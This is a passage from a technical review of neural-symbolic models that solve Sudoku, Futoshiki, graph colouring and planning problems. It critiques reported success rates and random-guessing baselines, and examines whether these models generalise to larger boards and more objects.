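Training used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes the moves of successful attempts more likely. As in the 2019 experiments, the network received a reward of 1 for finishing and lost 0.01 for each move. If an empty cell had no legal digit left, the program erased everything the network had written and restarted the board. Training began with three empty cells and a limit of 81 moves, and both gradually increased.

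Hathidara and Pandey argue that their predicates are lifted and so apply to every Sudoku, "irrespective of its configuration or complexity". Each part of the input layer accepts predicates of only one arity, which they say makes the model more systematic. They increase the number of empty cells to test whether rules learned early in training still work on harder boards.

The predicates already contain much of what a Sudoku player has to know. The definition of isSubMat includes the 3×3 layout, so the network doesn't have to learn where the boxes begin and end. For a 16×16 puzzle, a person would have to rewrite the predicate for 4×4 boxes. The other two predicates each contain a quantifier. For example, isRow(r, x) means that row r holds x in some column.

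Hathidara and Pandey could have supplied the single predicate Cell(r, c, x), meaning that the cell in row r and column c holds x. This is just as lifted, and a network of breadth 3 can compute isRow and isColumn from it with Reduce. isSubMat is harder to compute. Even if the input showed which rows and which columns belong to the same group of three, its natural definition relates two rows, a column and a digit at once, which takes breadth 4. Precomputing isSubMat therefore saves the network its hardest step. However, the three predicates do not show which cells are empty, as Cell would.

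### Success rates and step limits

The table shows the share of boards that the network solved within each limit on the number of steps.

| Empty cells | 81 steps | 150 steps | 400 steps | 729 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.68 (80 steps) | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Hathidara and Pandey conclude that the success rate is proportional to the step limit divided by the number of empty cells. The success rate does rise with more steps and fall with more empty cells, but not proportionally. With five empty cells, nine times as many steps raised the success rate by only a quarter.

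Hathidara and Pandey also state that the network reaches 100% with three to ten empty cells, although their detailed results cover only three, five and eight. Al Machot (2023), in *Bridging Logic and Learning*, names this narrow range as the study's main limitation. For the question of size, a more serious limitation is that Hathidara and Pandey report results only for 9×9 boards, although they mention dimensions among the settings they varied. They also report no results for a network that reads the raw grid or for random play. Because the training curriculum raised the number of empty cells, the results do not show that the network can handle more empty cells than it was trained on. Of the six tests set out earlier, the study covers only new instances of the same size.

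Hathidara and Pandey compared the network only with backtracking, the standard method of trying digits in turn and going back after a dead end. Backtracking took about 0.00045 seconds per board, while the network took up to 2 seconds with ten empty cells and a limit of 729 steps. They explain that backtracking needs only as many steps as there are empty cells, and that the network was slowest when the board had to start again. A backtracking program makes the same three checks that the predicates encode, so the comparison shows how few steps a solver needs if it applies them consistently.

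### One rule for a nearly full board

The checks combine into a single lifted rule:

Place(r, c, x) ← ¬isRow(r, x) ∧ ¬isColumn(c, x) ∧ ¬isSubMat(r, c, x)

In words, write x in a cell if x is missing from the cell's row, column and box. A Neural Logic Machine can compute this in one layer, for instance with the score

10 − 20 × isRow(r, x) − 20 × isColumn(c, x) − 20 × isSubMat(r, c, x)

The score is 10 if x is missing from the row, column and submatrix, and −10 or lower otherwise. After the softmax, a gap of 20 gives odds of about 485 million to one.

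Puzzles made by erasing a few cells of a solved grid are easy for this rule, and solving them takes no search and hardly any chained inference. The erased digit is always missing from the cell's row, column and box, so the rule proposes the right digit for every empty cell, and it rarely proposes a second one. If the erased cells are random, every empty cell has exactly one legal digit on about 99.6% of boards with three empty cells and on roughly 80% of boards with eight.

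The rule's usual mistake is to write in a cell that is already full, which can happen when two copies of the same digit have been erased. Suppose a 5 is erased from row 1, column 2 and another from row 2, column 5. Rows 1 and 2, columns 2 and 5, and the boxes containing these cells now all lack a 5. The rule correctly proposes a 5 for both empty cells, but also for row 1, column 5 and row 2, column 2, which hold other digits.

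A better rule cannot always avoid this. If both of those full cells hold an 8, swapping the 5s with the 8s produces another valid solved grid. Erasing the 5s from either grid gives the same three tables, but the empty cells are in different places. A network that receives only these predicates cannot distinguish the two boards, regardless of its number of layers or training time. A fourth predicate, Empty(r, c), would remove the problem.

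These mistakes should add very few moves, however. If wrong proposals leave the board unchanged, a short calculation shows that a player picking at random among the rule's proposals needs on average about 3.2 moves for three empty cells, 5.5 for five and 9.5 for eight. Even if each mistake forced the player to start again, most boards would take far fewer than 80 moves.

The trained network needed many more steps. If each of its moves had the same chance of filling a cell correctly, the success rates at the lowest step limit would correspond to about one correct move in 14 with three empty cells, one in 12 with five and one in 9 with eight. At one correct move in 9, 150 steps would be enough for 99.5% of the boards with eight empty cells, but the network solved 92%, so some boards took longer than a constant rate would predict. The penalty of 0.01 per move favoured short solutions during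 training, so it is hard to argue that the network had learned the rule but had no incentive to follow it. The need for hundreds of steps counts against the idea that training recovered a clean lifted rule.

### What random guessing would achieve

A generous step limit also helps a player who has learned nothing. Hathidara and Pandey do not report a score for such a player, but one is easy to calculate under two simple assumptions about how the player guesses.

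Suppose first that every guess picks one of the remaining empty cells and one of the nine digits at random, and that a wrong guess leaves the board as it was. Each guess is right with probability 1/9, however many cells are still empty. The chance of filling k cells within N steps is therefore the chance of at least k successes in N independent tries:

1 − Σ C(N, j) (1/9)^j (8/9)^(N − j), summed over j from 0 to k − 1

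If the player instead guesses among all 81 × 9 = 729 combinations of a cell and a digit, including cells already full, each empty cell has only a 1 in 729 chance of receiving its correct digit at any step. The last two columns of the table show the results of these calculations, next to the network's reported scores.

| Empty cells | Step limit | Network | Guessing among empty cells | Guessing among all 729 combinations |
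|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 | 0.94 | 0.996 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 729 | 1.00 | above 0.999 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 81 | 0.80 | 0.954 | below 0.001 |
| 5 | 150 | 0.96 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |
| 5 | 729 | 1.00 | above 0.999 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 80 | 0.68 | 0.676 | below 0.001 |
| 8 | 150 | 0.92 | 0.995 | below 0.001 |
| 8 | 729 | 1.00 | above 0.999 | 0.03 |

The two baselines lead to opposite conclusions. A player who guesses among the empty cells does at least about as well as the network at every setting, and clearly better with five empty cells and 81 steps. A player who also never repeats a guess does better still, and always fills eight empty cells within 72 steps because there are only 72 combinations to try. But if the network had to choose among all 729 combinations, it did far better than chance and must have learned a good deal about which moves are legal.

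It is unclear from Hathidara and Pandey's description which comparison is fair. They write that the output layer provides "the empty cell position", which suggests that the network could choose only among empty cells. But none of its predicates marks which cells are empty, and their highest step limit, 729, equals the number of cell and digit combinations on the whole board. They also don't say what happens to the board after an illegal move. If a wrong entry stays in place until the next restart, both baselines are too high. They could have settled this by running a random player in the same program.

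### Overfitting and nearly full boards

Hathidara and Pandey consider whether the network might have overfitted, meaning that it fits its training boards without having learned anything general. They are confident that overfitting does not explain the high success rate, because the network receives random combinations of grids and numbers of empty cells. According to the description of their published code, *neuro symbolic sudoku solver*, the program draws its grids at random from a public collection of one million Sudokus. The description does not mention a separate set of grids for testing.

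The reply is convincing about memorisation. There are about 32 billion ways to erase eight cells from a single solved grid, and the network never sees the grid anyway. But random selection cannot rule out a rule that works only on nearly full boards, because every board in the experiment had 73 to 78 of its 81 cells filled in. On such boards, several different rules give almost the same answers.

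Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, ran into this problem in a different system. Their neural network receives the coordinates of two cells and predicts which pairs of digits the cells cannot hold together, and a separate exact solver uses these predictions to complete the puzzle. They first trained the network to predict each cell of a solved grid from the other 80. One kind of constraint is enough for this task, because the other eight digits in a cell's row, for example, already determine its value. The network learned only some of the rules, and the system failed completely on real puzzles.

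The remedy was to ignore ten randomly chosen cells for each prediction, so that no single kind of constraint was always enough. The network then learned all 810 constraints between pairs of cells and no false ones. After training on 100 grids, the system solved all 1,000 test puzzles with 17 hints, the smallest number that can determine a unique solution. Because Defresne and colleagues could inspect the learned constraints, they can say that the result extends to every 9×9 Sudoku.

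Hathidara and Pandey's boards had three or more empty cells, and their network learned from rewards, so it did not necessarily have the same problem. But their tests were unlikely to reveal it, because on a board with three random empty cells, the cells usually lie in three different rows, and a player who looks only at rows then completes the puzzle correctly.

The Place rule is also not enough for boards with 17 hints, where many cells have several legal digits and a legal move is often wrong. Defresne and colleagues list results for a diffusion model, a network that reads the raw grid and refines its answer over many passes. It solved at least 99.2% of puzzles with an average of 33.8 hints, but only 0.2% of puzzles with 17. Even the easier puzzles average fewer than half as many filled cells as the boards in the Neural Logic Machine experiment.

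### A convolutional network on harder puzzles

Hathidara and Pandey write that their network can solve tasks on which conventional deep learning may fail, but they did not train a conventional network on their boards. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023) report what looks like the missing baseline in *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning*. They trained a ten-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images, which reads the grid together with a mask marking the empty cells and fills in the whole board at once. It completed 16.8% of 1,000 test puzzles without an error. They state that all the puzzles had ten missing entries. If so, the contrast with the Neural Logic Machine's 100% on puzzles with eight missing entries would look dramatic.

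The figure of ten is almost certainly a mistake. The puzzles come from *SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019), which gives an average of 36.2 filled cells, leaving about 45 empty. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023) and Defresne and colleagues also give 36.2, while *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) repeats the figure of ten for the same 10,000 puzzles. Wang and colleagues also tested a convolutional network of the same design on these puzzles, and it solved 15.1%, close to the later 16.8%.

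A single error spoils a board, so the number of empty cells greatly affects how hard it is to solve. If a network's errors were independent, solving 16.8% of boards with 45 empty cells would require about 96% accuracy per cell, which would be enough to solve about 73% of boards with eight empty cells in one attempt. Real errors are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why the raw percentages are hard to compare. The protocols also differ. The convolutional network learned from solved examples and had one attempt at each board, while the Neural Logic Machine learned by trial and error and had up to 729 moves.

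Comparing networks on the same puzzles is a fairer test of what logic contributes. Ahmed and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards outputs for satisfying the rules of Sudoku. This raised the convolutional network's score from 16.8% to 22.1% when the term treated the constraints as independent, and to 28.0% when it accounted for the strongest dependencies between them. Adding the rules therefore helped, but the network still failed on most boards.

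Wang and colleagues got much better results without supplying the rules. Their network, SATNet, contains a layer that solves a softened version of a logical satisfiability problem, and it learns the problem's constraints from training. It receives the grid as 729 separate bits, with no information about rows, columns or boxes, and it solved 98.3% of the test puzzles. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the bits in the same way on every board, SATNet again solved 98.3%, while the convolutional network fell from 15.1% to zero, evidently because it had depended on the layout of the grid. So a network can learn the constraints of Sudoku without row, column and box predicates, although SATNet's 729 inputs limit it to 9×9 boards.

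### Reinforcement learning with the rules supplied

Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared reinforcement learning on Sudoku with and without symbolic constraints. Their boards range from 2×2 to 5×5, and the condition for a legal move covers only rows and columns. They supply the rules, but a network has to work out from the board's encoding which statements about the current board are true, such as "position (1, 1) is number 1". Its only feedback for this is whether a move broke a rule. The system sets the probability of every move it judges illegal to zero and rescales the others.

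On the 5×5 board, 4.3% of this system's training episodes contained an illegal move, compared with 100% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method without the constraints. The constrained system's final reward was 2.7, and PPO's was −5.2. Both methods earned 1.3 on the 2×2 board, but on the 3×3 board the constrained system earned 1.6 and PPO earned −0.4.

In a small experiment that shows where the advantage comes from, Han and colleagues used a single illegal move to train both their system and a PPO variant that penalises violations. The PPO variant lowered the probability of only that move, while their system lowered the probability of four moves, because the symbolic rule that made the first move illegal also excluded the other three.

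These results are evidence that explicit constraints make learning faster and reduce illegal moves, but not that they help with unseen sizes. Han and colleagues report results for each board size separately and do not test whether a network trained on one size works on another. Their constraints are also grounded rather than lifted, since each statement concerns a particular cell and number. The 5×5 version with images of digits takes 125 statements and 782 clauses, and a 6×6 board would need a new set. Hathidara and Pandey's predicates would need only a new definition of the boxes for a new board size.

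## Learned puzzle solvers tested on larger boards

A solver trained on 9×9 Sudokus must handle more cells and seven new digits on a 16×16 board. Each cell also has 39 neighbours (cells in the same row, column or box) instead of 20. Most of Dong and colleagues' tasks had no new values at larger sizes, because the answer for each object or pair was always yes or no.

### One rule for every board size

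A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, the values they may take, and constraints on which values can occur together. Nandwani, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Models for Output-Space Invariance in Combinatorial Problems*, asked whether a network can train on a problem with few values and then solve the same problem with more. To say what "the same problem" means, they use a lifted constraint problem, whose constraints name no particular variables or values. For Sudoku, one constraint is enough:

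Neighbour(c, d) → Value(c) ≠ Value(d)

The rule is that neighbouring cells must hold different digits. Listing a board's cells, digits and neighbouring pairs applies the rule to that board. A 9×9 board has 810 neighbouring pairs and a 16×16 board has 4,992. The same rule describes graph colouring if nodes replace cells and colours replace digits.

The networks in this study receive partly filled puzzles, their solutions, and a graph that shows which cells are neighbours. They do not receive the rule, so they have to learn what an edge in the graph means. This is less help than Hathidara and Pandey's predicates provide, but the graph still includes the layout of the boxes, which a program has to work out for each board size.

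### What the earlier networks fixed in advance

Nandwani and colleagues built on a graph neural network that *Recurrent Relational Networks* (Palm, Paquet and Winther, 2017) trained on 9×9 Sudokus. The network has one node per cell and an edge between every two neighbours. In each step, a small network computes a message for every edge from the states of its two cells. Another small network then updates each cell's state from its old state, its original content and the sum of its incoming messages. The weights are the same for every cell, edge and step. At the end, an output layer turns each cell's state into nine scores, one per digit.

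The network solved 94.1% of puzzles with 17 hints after 32 steps, the number used in training, and 96.6% after 64 steps. A version limited to one step solved none. The input also included each cell's row and column number, but replacing these with zeros after training left the accuracy practically unchanged at 96.7%. The trained network evidently relied on the edges alone, so its reasoning did not depend on where a cell lies on the board. That reasoning could in principle work on a larger board, but the network cannot read or write a tenth digit.

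SATNet, Wang and colleagues' network from 2019, fixes more in advance. It replaces each true-or-false variable with a unit vector so that training can adjust the logical constraints gradually. These constraints form a matrix of weights with a separate column for each digit in each cell. SATNet therefore can't apply what it learns about one cell to another, and a larger board needs columns that haven't been trained.

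### Two ways to make room for new digits

Nandwani and colleagues' binarised model replaces each cell with one true-or-false node per digit, such as "cell 5 holds a 3". Edges join the nodes for the same digit in neighbouring cells, and the nodes for different digits in the same cell. In Sudoku, every edge therefore joins two statements that cannot both be true. An edge means the same thing on a 9×9 board, which has 729 nodes and 10,206 edges, as on a 16×16 board, which has 4,096 nodes and 110,592 edges. The network needs only three starting vectors, for "true", "false" and "unknown", none of which is specific to a digit. After 32 steps, each cell takes the digit whose node has the highest probability.

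The multi-valued model keeps one node per cell and adds one node per digit. A filled cell has an edge to its own digit, and an empty cell has edges to all digits. This graph is much smaller, with 90 nodes for a 9×9 board and 272 for a 16×16 one. But each digit now needs its own starting vector, and 9×9 puzzles use only nine of these vectors. Nandwani and colleagues therefore gave the model 16 vectors and randomly assigned nine of them to the digits of each training puzzle. This trains all 16 vectors, though never more than nine at once. The designer has to know the size of the largest test board before training.

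They also tried writing each digit as a binary number, with one node per bit. This encoding uses only a few nodes per cell and can represent any number of digits, but it failed to generalise to larger value sets in their experiments.

### Sudoku from 9×9 to 16×16

Nandwani and colleagues trained both models on 10,000 9×9 puzzles and tested them on boards up to 16×16. The table shows the percentage of boards solved without an error and the percentage of correct cells, averaged over three training runs. The figure after ± is the standard deviation between runs.

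| Board | Share of cells empty | Binarised, boards | Binarised, cells | Multi-valued, boards | Multi-valued, cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 58–79% | 99.1 ± 0.1 | 99.9 | 92.8 ± 0.1 | 98.5 |
| 10×10 | 30–62% | 99.9 ± 0.04 | 99.99 | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 99.96 |
| 12×12 | 30–58% | 99.6 ± 0.1 | 99.96 | 88.3 ± 6.1 | 99.4 |
| 15×15 | 30–57% | 63.1 ± 45.7 | 95.6 | 29.3 ± 13.7 | 97.0 |
| 16×16 | 30–58% | 27.3 ± 23.8 | 88.4 | 19.7 ± 14.0 | 96.3 |

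The 12×12 result is good evidence that a network can handle digits that were not in its training data. The binarised model solved nearly every board in all three runs, although these boards have three new digits and 63 more cells than the training boards.

The larger boards, though, started with a larger share of their cells filled in, because puzzles with a unique solution are harder to find at larger sizes. This probably explains why both models did better at 10×10 than at 9×9. The 12×12 test boards have 43 to 84 empty cells, not far from the 47 to 64 on the 9×9 boards, but the 16×16 boards have 76 to 148. The sharp drop between 12×12 and 15×15 therefore coincides with a large increase in the number of cells to fill, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of more empty cells from that of more digits.

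The average and the standard deviation of 45.7 at 15×15 together imply that one of the three runs must have scored between 10% and 12% and the other two at least 77%. Yet all three were almost equally accurate at 9×9, the training size, so accuracy there did not predict which run would fail on larger boards. Dong and colleagues reported stronger generalisation for the Neural Logic Machine, whose successful runs on small problems also solved the large ones.

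At 24×24 and 25×25, the binarised model solved no boards and got fewer than 8% of cells right. The score includes the hints, which filled at least half of the cells on these boards, so a network that only copied them would have scored at least 50%. The model must have replaced most of the hints with wrong digits.

The multi-valued model used little enough memory to be trained further on 8,000 puzzles of size 24×24. It then solved 54.6% of new 24×24 boards, 43.8% of 25×25 boards and 90.4% of 16×16 boards. Only the 25×25 boards were larger than those used in training, and only by one row, one column and one digit.

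### Why most cells can be right on a failed board

A single wrong digit makes a solution incorrect, so a solver with the same accuracy per cell fails more often on larger boards. If errors were independent, a solver with 99.9% accuracy per cell would solve 92% of 9×9 boards, 77% of 16×16 boards and 54% of 25×25 boards.

The multi-valued model's errors at 16×16 were far from independent. With independent errors, its accuracy of 96.3% per cell would mean solving about one board in 15,000, but it solved nearly one in five. The boards it failed had about 12 wrong cells each on average. Such clustering is expected in Sudoku, because a wrong digit in one cell makes the network more likely to get that cell's neighbours wrong.

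Accuracy per cell is also inflated because it includes the hints, which are easy to copy. If the multi-valued model copied them all correctly, its 3.7% error rate at 16×16 amounts to roughly 8% of the cells it had to fill. The measure is still useful for distinguishing boards with a few wrong cells from boards with many. At 16×16, the binarised model solved more boards than the multi-valued model but got fewer cells right, so the boards it failed had many more wrong cells on average.

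### The Neural Logic Machine on Futoshiki and graph colouring

Futoshiki is a number puzzle without boxes in which each digit occurs once in every row and column, and signs between some adjacent cells show which is smaller. Nandwani and colleagues trained their models and two Neural Logic Machines, with 15 and 30 layers, on 12,300 puzzles of size 6×6. At every size, the share of empty cells ranged from about 30% to a maximum of between 65% and 70%, so the comparison between sizes is cleaner than for Sudoku. The table shows the percentage of boards solved.

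| Board | Neural Logic Machine, 15 layers | Neural Logic Machine, 30 layers | Multi-valued | Binarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 73.4 | 85.7 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| 8×8 | 48.7 | 63.5 | 71.6 | 93.4 |
| 10×10 | 37.5 | 55.9 | 38.5 | 83.5 |
| 12×12 | out of memory | out of memory | 12.0 | 68.2 |

The binarised model did best at every size, but even its accuracy fell by almost a third when the board doubled in width, with a standard deviation of 22 points at 12×12. The deeper Neural Logic Machine was less accurate than the multi-valued model on the smallest boards but more accurate by 9×9. More layers helped the Neural Logic Machine at every size, which suggests that these puzzles need longer chains of inference than 15 layers can provide.

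These scores do not contradict Dong and colleagues' results, which concern only networks that had mastered the small problems, because neither of these machines had mastered 6×6 boards. But the scores show that on a harder kind of problem, training may never produce a network that masters the small problems.

The multi-valued model's accuracy declined because it stored 12 starting vectors, to prepare for much larger boards, but never used more than six of them together in training. When Nandwani and colleagues trained a version with only seven vectors, accuracy on 7×7 boards rose from 90.2% to 97.8%, about the same as the binarised model's.

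In graph colouring, the models were trained on partly coloured graphs that need four colours and tested on graphs that need up to seven. The binarised model coloured 96.7% of the five-colour graphs correctly and 94.4% of the seven-colour graphs. The multi-valued model fell from 97.7% to 72.2%. A Neural Logic Machine with 24 layers stayed between 71% and 73% from five to seven colours. But the seven-colour graphs had at most 80 nodes, compared with 150 for five colours, because larger ones took too long to generate. Where scores stayed steady, the smaller graphs may have offset the effect of the extra colours.

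### 531,441 pairs for one Sudoku

Nandwani and colleagues could not train a Neural Logic Machine successfully on Sudoku. When the network had more than 14 layers, a single 9×9 training puzzle did not fit into their graphics processor's 12 gigabytes of memory.

Memory ran out because each object was a combination of a cell and a digit, as in the binarised model, which gives 81 × 9 = 729 objects. A predicate of arity two needs a table with 729 × 729 = 531,441 entries. Every layer holds several such tables, and training has to keep them all in memory to work out how to adjust the weights. One predicate of arity three would need 387 million entries, and for a 16×16 board even a predicate of arity two needs 16.8 million.

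Most of these entries are of little use, because fewer than 4% of the 531,441 pairs consist of two statements that exclude each other. The binarised model computes messages only for those pairs, which are the edges of its graph, while a Neural Logic Machine computes a value for every pair. The sparse version that Xiao and colleagues developed for family trees might reduce this computation.

Other choices of objects give very different tables, and they also change what a "larger" problem is:

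| Objects | Number at 9×9 | Number at 16×16 | What a new digit requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 81 | 256 | New input and output weights |
| Cells and digits, as separate nodes | 90 | 272 | A spare vector prepared in training |
| Combinations of a cell and a digit | 729 | 4,096 | No new weights |
| Numbers that serve as rows, columns and digits | 9 | 16 | No new weights |

Going from a 9×9 to a 16×16 board multiplies the number of objects by 3.2 if the objects are cells, 5.6 if they are combinations of a cell and a number, and 1.8 if they are numbers. A statement such as "the network generalised to twice as many objects" therefore means little without a description of the objects.

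Using numbers as objects, as Hathidara and Pandey's demonstration does, saves a great deal of memory, because the predicate Cell(r, c, x) describes a complete 9×9 board in 729 entries. However, it requires greater breadth, since a relation between two cells takes four arguments before any digit is included. Nandwani and colleagues' result shows only that one natural representation needs too much memory for Sudoku, not that every Neural Logic Machine would fail on the puzzle.

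### Digits without identities, boards without a neighbour graph

A more recent design treats digits alike without receiving a graph of neighbours. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) builds on two small networks that refine a complete answer over many passes, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model. Both learn a separate vector for each digit, so neither can handle a board with digits absent from training. SE-RRM, the new model, keeps a state for every combination of a cell and a digit, much like the binarised model, and uses the same vector for all digits. Swapping two digits throughout a puzzle therefore swaps them in the answer and changes nothing else.

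Freinschlag and colleagues trained all three models on 1,000 puzzles of size 9×9, plus altered copies of them. SE-RRM solved 93.7% of new 9×9 boards and 95.5% of 4×4 boards. The two older models solved 63.5% and 71.9% of the new 9×9 boards. They could also accept 4×4 boards, which contain no new digits, but solved none of them.

SE-RRM solved none of the 216 puzzles at 16×16 and none of the 42 at 25×25. It filled 52% of the empty cells correctly at 16×16 and 31% at 25×25, compared with about 6% and 4% for random guessing, so some of what it learned carried over to the larger boards.

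The binarised model did better at 16×16, but its input specifies which cells are neighbours, while SE-RRM has to infer this from the cells' positions, and box size changes with board size. This may account for part of the gap, although SE-RRM's success at 4×4, where boxes are 2×2, shows that it can handle some change in box size. The two sets of puzzles also differ, so the scores are not directly comparable.

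### What an exact solver contributes

An exact solver searches systematically until it finds values that satisfy every constraint it is given or proves that none exist. With the right constraints and enough time, it is correct on boards of any size. When a system combines a network with such a solver, its success on larger boards may therefore have little or nothing to do with what the network learned.

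In *G-RRM*, Bertram, Bhavnani and colleagues (2026) trained SE-RRM further on a small set of larger puzzles, which they describe as 100 puzzles. The network alone then solved 22.0% of 16×16 boards and 51.1% of 25×25 boards, although the 25×25 boards were easier in one respect, with 50% of cells empty compared with 63% on the 16×16 boards. They then passed the network's answers to exact solvers, which try the suggested digits first and try others if those fail. The combined system is guaranteed to find a correct solution, but that guarantee comes from the exact solver and would hold even if the network were untrained.

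The network can change only how fast a solver runs. On 9×9 boards, its suggestions made a simple backtracking program 33 times as fast at the median. Glucose, a modern solver, became 1.7 times as fast at 9×9 and 1.1 times as fast at 25×25, and its gain at 16×16 was not statistically significant. When a suggestion contained errors, no solver gained significantly at any size. These speedups leave out the time needed to run the network, while Glucose alone took about 6 milliseconds for a typical 25×25 board.

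The solver needs every constraint written out, and the number of clauses grows from 11,988 at 9×9 to 752,500 at 25×25. A program generates them all from the same few lifted rules, which people supplied.

Other systems learn the constraints and leave only the search to a solver. In *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an image-recognition network and a set of constraints together, using pictures of Sudoku boards and their solutions. Each constraint covers some of the 729 statements of the form "this cell holds this digit" and sets how many of them must be true. After removing duplicates, they had exactly the 324 constraints of 9×9 Sudoku, such as "exactly one cell in row 1 holds a 5".

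One test of transfer trained systems on Sudoku puzzles with 31 to 42 hints and tested them on puzzles with 17 to 34. The proposed system got 95.5% of boards completely right when the number of hints matched its training and 93.9% on the puzzles with 17 to 34. A recurrent Transformer that had to do the solving itself dropped from 90.5% to 21.3%, and an improved version of SATNet dropped from 67.3% to 1.4%. The constraints of Sudoku are the same however many hints there are, so a solver that has them all can solve harder puzzles. The proposed system's remaining errors came from misread images.

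This is transfer to harder boards of the same size. Each of the 324 constraints refers to particular cells and digits, so a 16×16 board would need 1,024 new ones. Exact search can also become slow. In a route-planning task on a 20×20 grid, the solver took more than two hours on some inputs.

### Learning the rule that writes the constraints

To handle other sizes, a system has to learn the lifted rule that generates such lists. *Generalizing Constraint Models in Constraint Acquisition* (Tsouros, Berden and colleagues, 2024) describes GenCon, which starts from the complete list of constraints for one puzzle. It trains a classifier, such as a decision tree, to tell the real constraints from other possible ones. The classifier's inputs are features of each candidate, such as whether its two cells share a row, column or block, rather than the cells' names. It can therefore learn rules such as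 "any two cells in the same row must differ", which GenCon uses to write out the constraints for a new size.

Tsouros and colleagues trained on one Sudoku instance at a time and tested on nine others, with grids from 4×4 to 16×16 and blocks of various shapes. Most classifiers recovered nearly all the constraints and added few false ones. With features that described the blocks explicitly, every classifier reached 100%. In an exam-timetabling task, the method produced unnecessary constraints when several quantities in the training instance happened to be equal. If a timetable has as many courses per semester as time slots per day, that instance alone cannot show which number a rule depends on.

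*Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (Simonis, 2026) describes a tool that learns a puzzle's constraints from correct and incorrect solutions at several sizes. It tests 50 types of constraint on standard groups of cells, including rows, columns and square blocks, and keeps the combinations that hold at every size. It then looks for formulas that link the numbers in these constraints to the size of the problem, and writes a program for an exact solver. On 15 kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, it classified every test case correctly. Learning all 15 took ten minutes on a laptop.

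These tools achieve the kind of transfer that the neural solvers lacked at 16×16, but they are given more knowledge in advance. The square block is already in Simonis's catalogue, so the tool only has to select it. On a variant of the problem of placing chess queens so that none attacks another, the tool scored 100% despite missing a rule about repeated knight's moves, which no combination in its catalogue could express. None of the test cases depended on that rule, and the error became apparent only when the tool generated new solutions, most of which were wrong.

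## Planning policies tested with more objects

A planning problem asks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Planning researchers describe such problems in two parts. The domain lists the predicates and the action schemas, which are actions stated with variables. The instance lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal. In a version of the blocks world with a robot hand that holds one block at a time, one schema is

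Unstack(x, y)

- requires On(x, y), Clear(x) and HandEmpty
- makes Holding(x) and Clear(y) true
- makes On(x, y), Clear(x) and HandEmpty false

A blocks world instance with five blocks and one with 500 share all their predicates and schemas, so the domain is a set of lifted rules about what each action does. A policy adds a rule for choosing the next action from the current facts and the goal. A person can state a blocks world policy that works at any size, such as putting every block on the table and then building the target towers from the bottom up. Planning is a natural test of whether a network trained on small instances learns such a rule. An instance usually has many solutions of different lengths, unlike a Sudoku, so a test should report how many actions a policy takes as well as whether it reaches the goal.

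### Action Schema Networks

Toyer, Trevizan and colleagues (2017), in *Action Schema Networks*, based the network's connections on the planning domain. The network alternates between action layers, which have a small unit for every possible action, such as Unstack(A, B), and fact layers, which have one for every possible fact, such as On(A, B). Each unit is connected only to the units for facts or actions that the action schemas link to it. Within a layer, units share weights if their actions come from the same schema or their facts use the same predicate. A fact may be linked to any number of actions, so its unit takes the maximum over their outputs. The same weights can therefore be used for every instance of the domain.

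The networks had three action layers and two fact layers, so they could link only facts that were a few actions apart. To compensate, Toyer and colleagues added information about landmarks to the input. A landmark is a set of actions, at least one of which must occur in any optimal plan for a simplified version of the problem. Landmarks give the networks some information about distant parts of the problem, but a classical planning algorithm has to compute them for each state.

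The test domains include actions that sometimes fail. In one, a car has to cross a triangular road network where any move may cause a flat tyre, and the safest route follows the outer edge. The neural networks trained on problems with at most 28 locations but reached the goal in every test run, including those with 861, because following the edge requires only local information.

The blocks world was harder. Networks trained on 5 to 9 blocks solved all the original test problems, with or without landmarks. Toyer and colleagues then generated 60 more problems with 10 to 35 blocks. Only the network with landmarks solved them all, which exposed a weakness in the other network that the original test had not shown. Whether a block is in its final position depends on every block below it, and in a tall tower five layers cannot check them all.

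### Ordered subgoals and regression width

*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* by Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) examines how much depth and breadth a domain needs. It starts from backward search, an old planning method that finds an action that would achieve the goal, treats that action's requirements as subgoals, and repeats. Plain backward search keeps all the open subgoals in one set, which can grow without limit. Mao and colleagues instead achieve the subgoals one at a time, in a fixed order, while protecting those earlier results that later steps might undo.

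As an example, suppose that C is on A, A is on B, the hand is empty, and the goal is Clear(B). The last action has to be Unstack(A, B), which has three requirements:

1. On(A, B) is already true. It needs no protection, because the best way of clearing A does not move A.
2. Clear(A) requires unstacking C, which leaves C in the hand.
3. HandEmpty requires putting C down somewhere. Clear(A) needs protection during this step, because putting C back on A would also empty the hand.

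The regression width is the largest number of conditions that the method has to protect at once. Here it is 1, and it stays at 1 for taller towers because they require more steps of the same kind but still only one protected condition at a time.

The definition also requires that the best plan for each subgoal extends to a best plan for the whole problem, as it does here. Mao and colleagues prove that, for problems of width k that meet this requirement, the number of search steps grows at most polynomially with N, the number of possible facts. The main factor is N^(k + 1), because each subproblem consists of one goal and at most k protected conditions.

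A network of breadth (k + 1) × β can carry out the search, where k is the number of protected conditions and β is the largest number of objects a fact can mention. This breadth is sufficient because a goal and k protected conditions together mention at most (k + 1) × β objects. The number of layers is proportional to the length of the plan. In the blocks world, k = 1 and β = 2, so breadth 4 is enough however many blocks there are.

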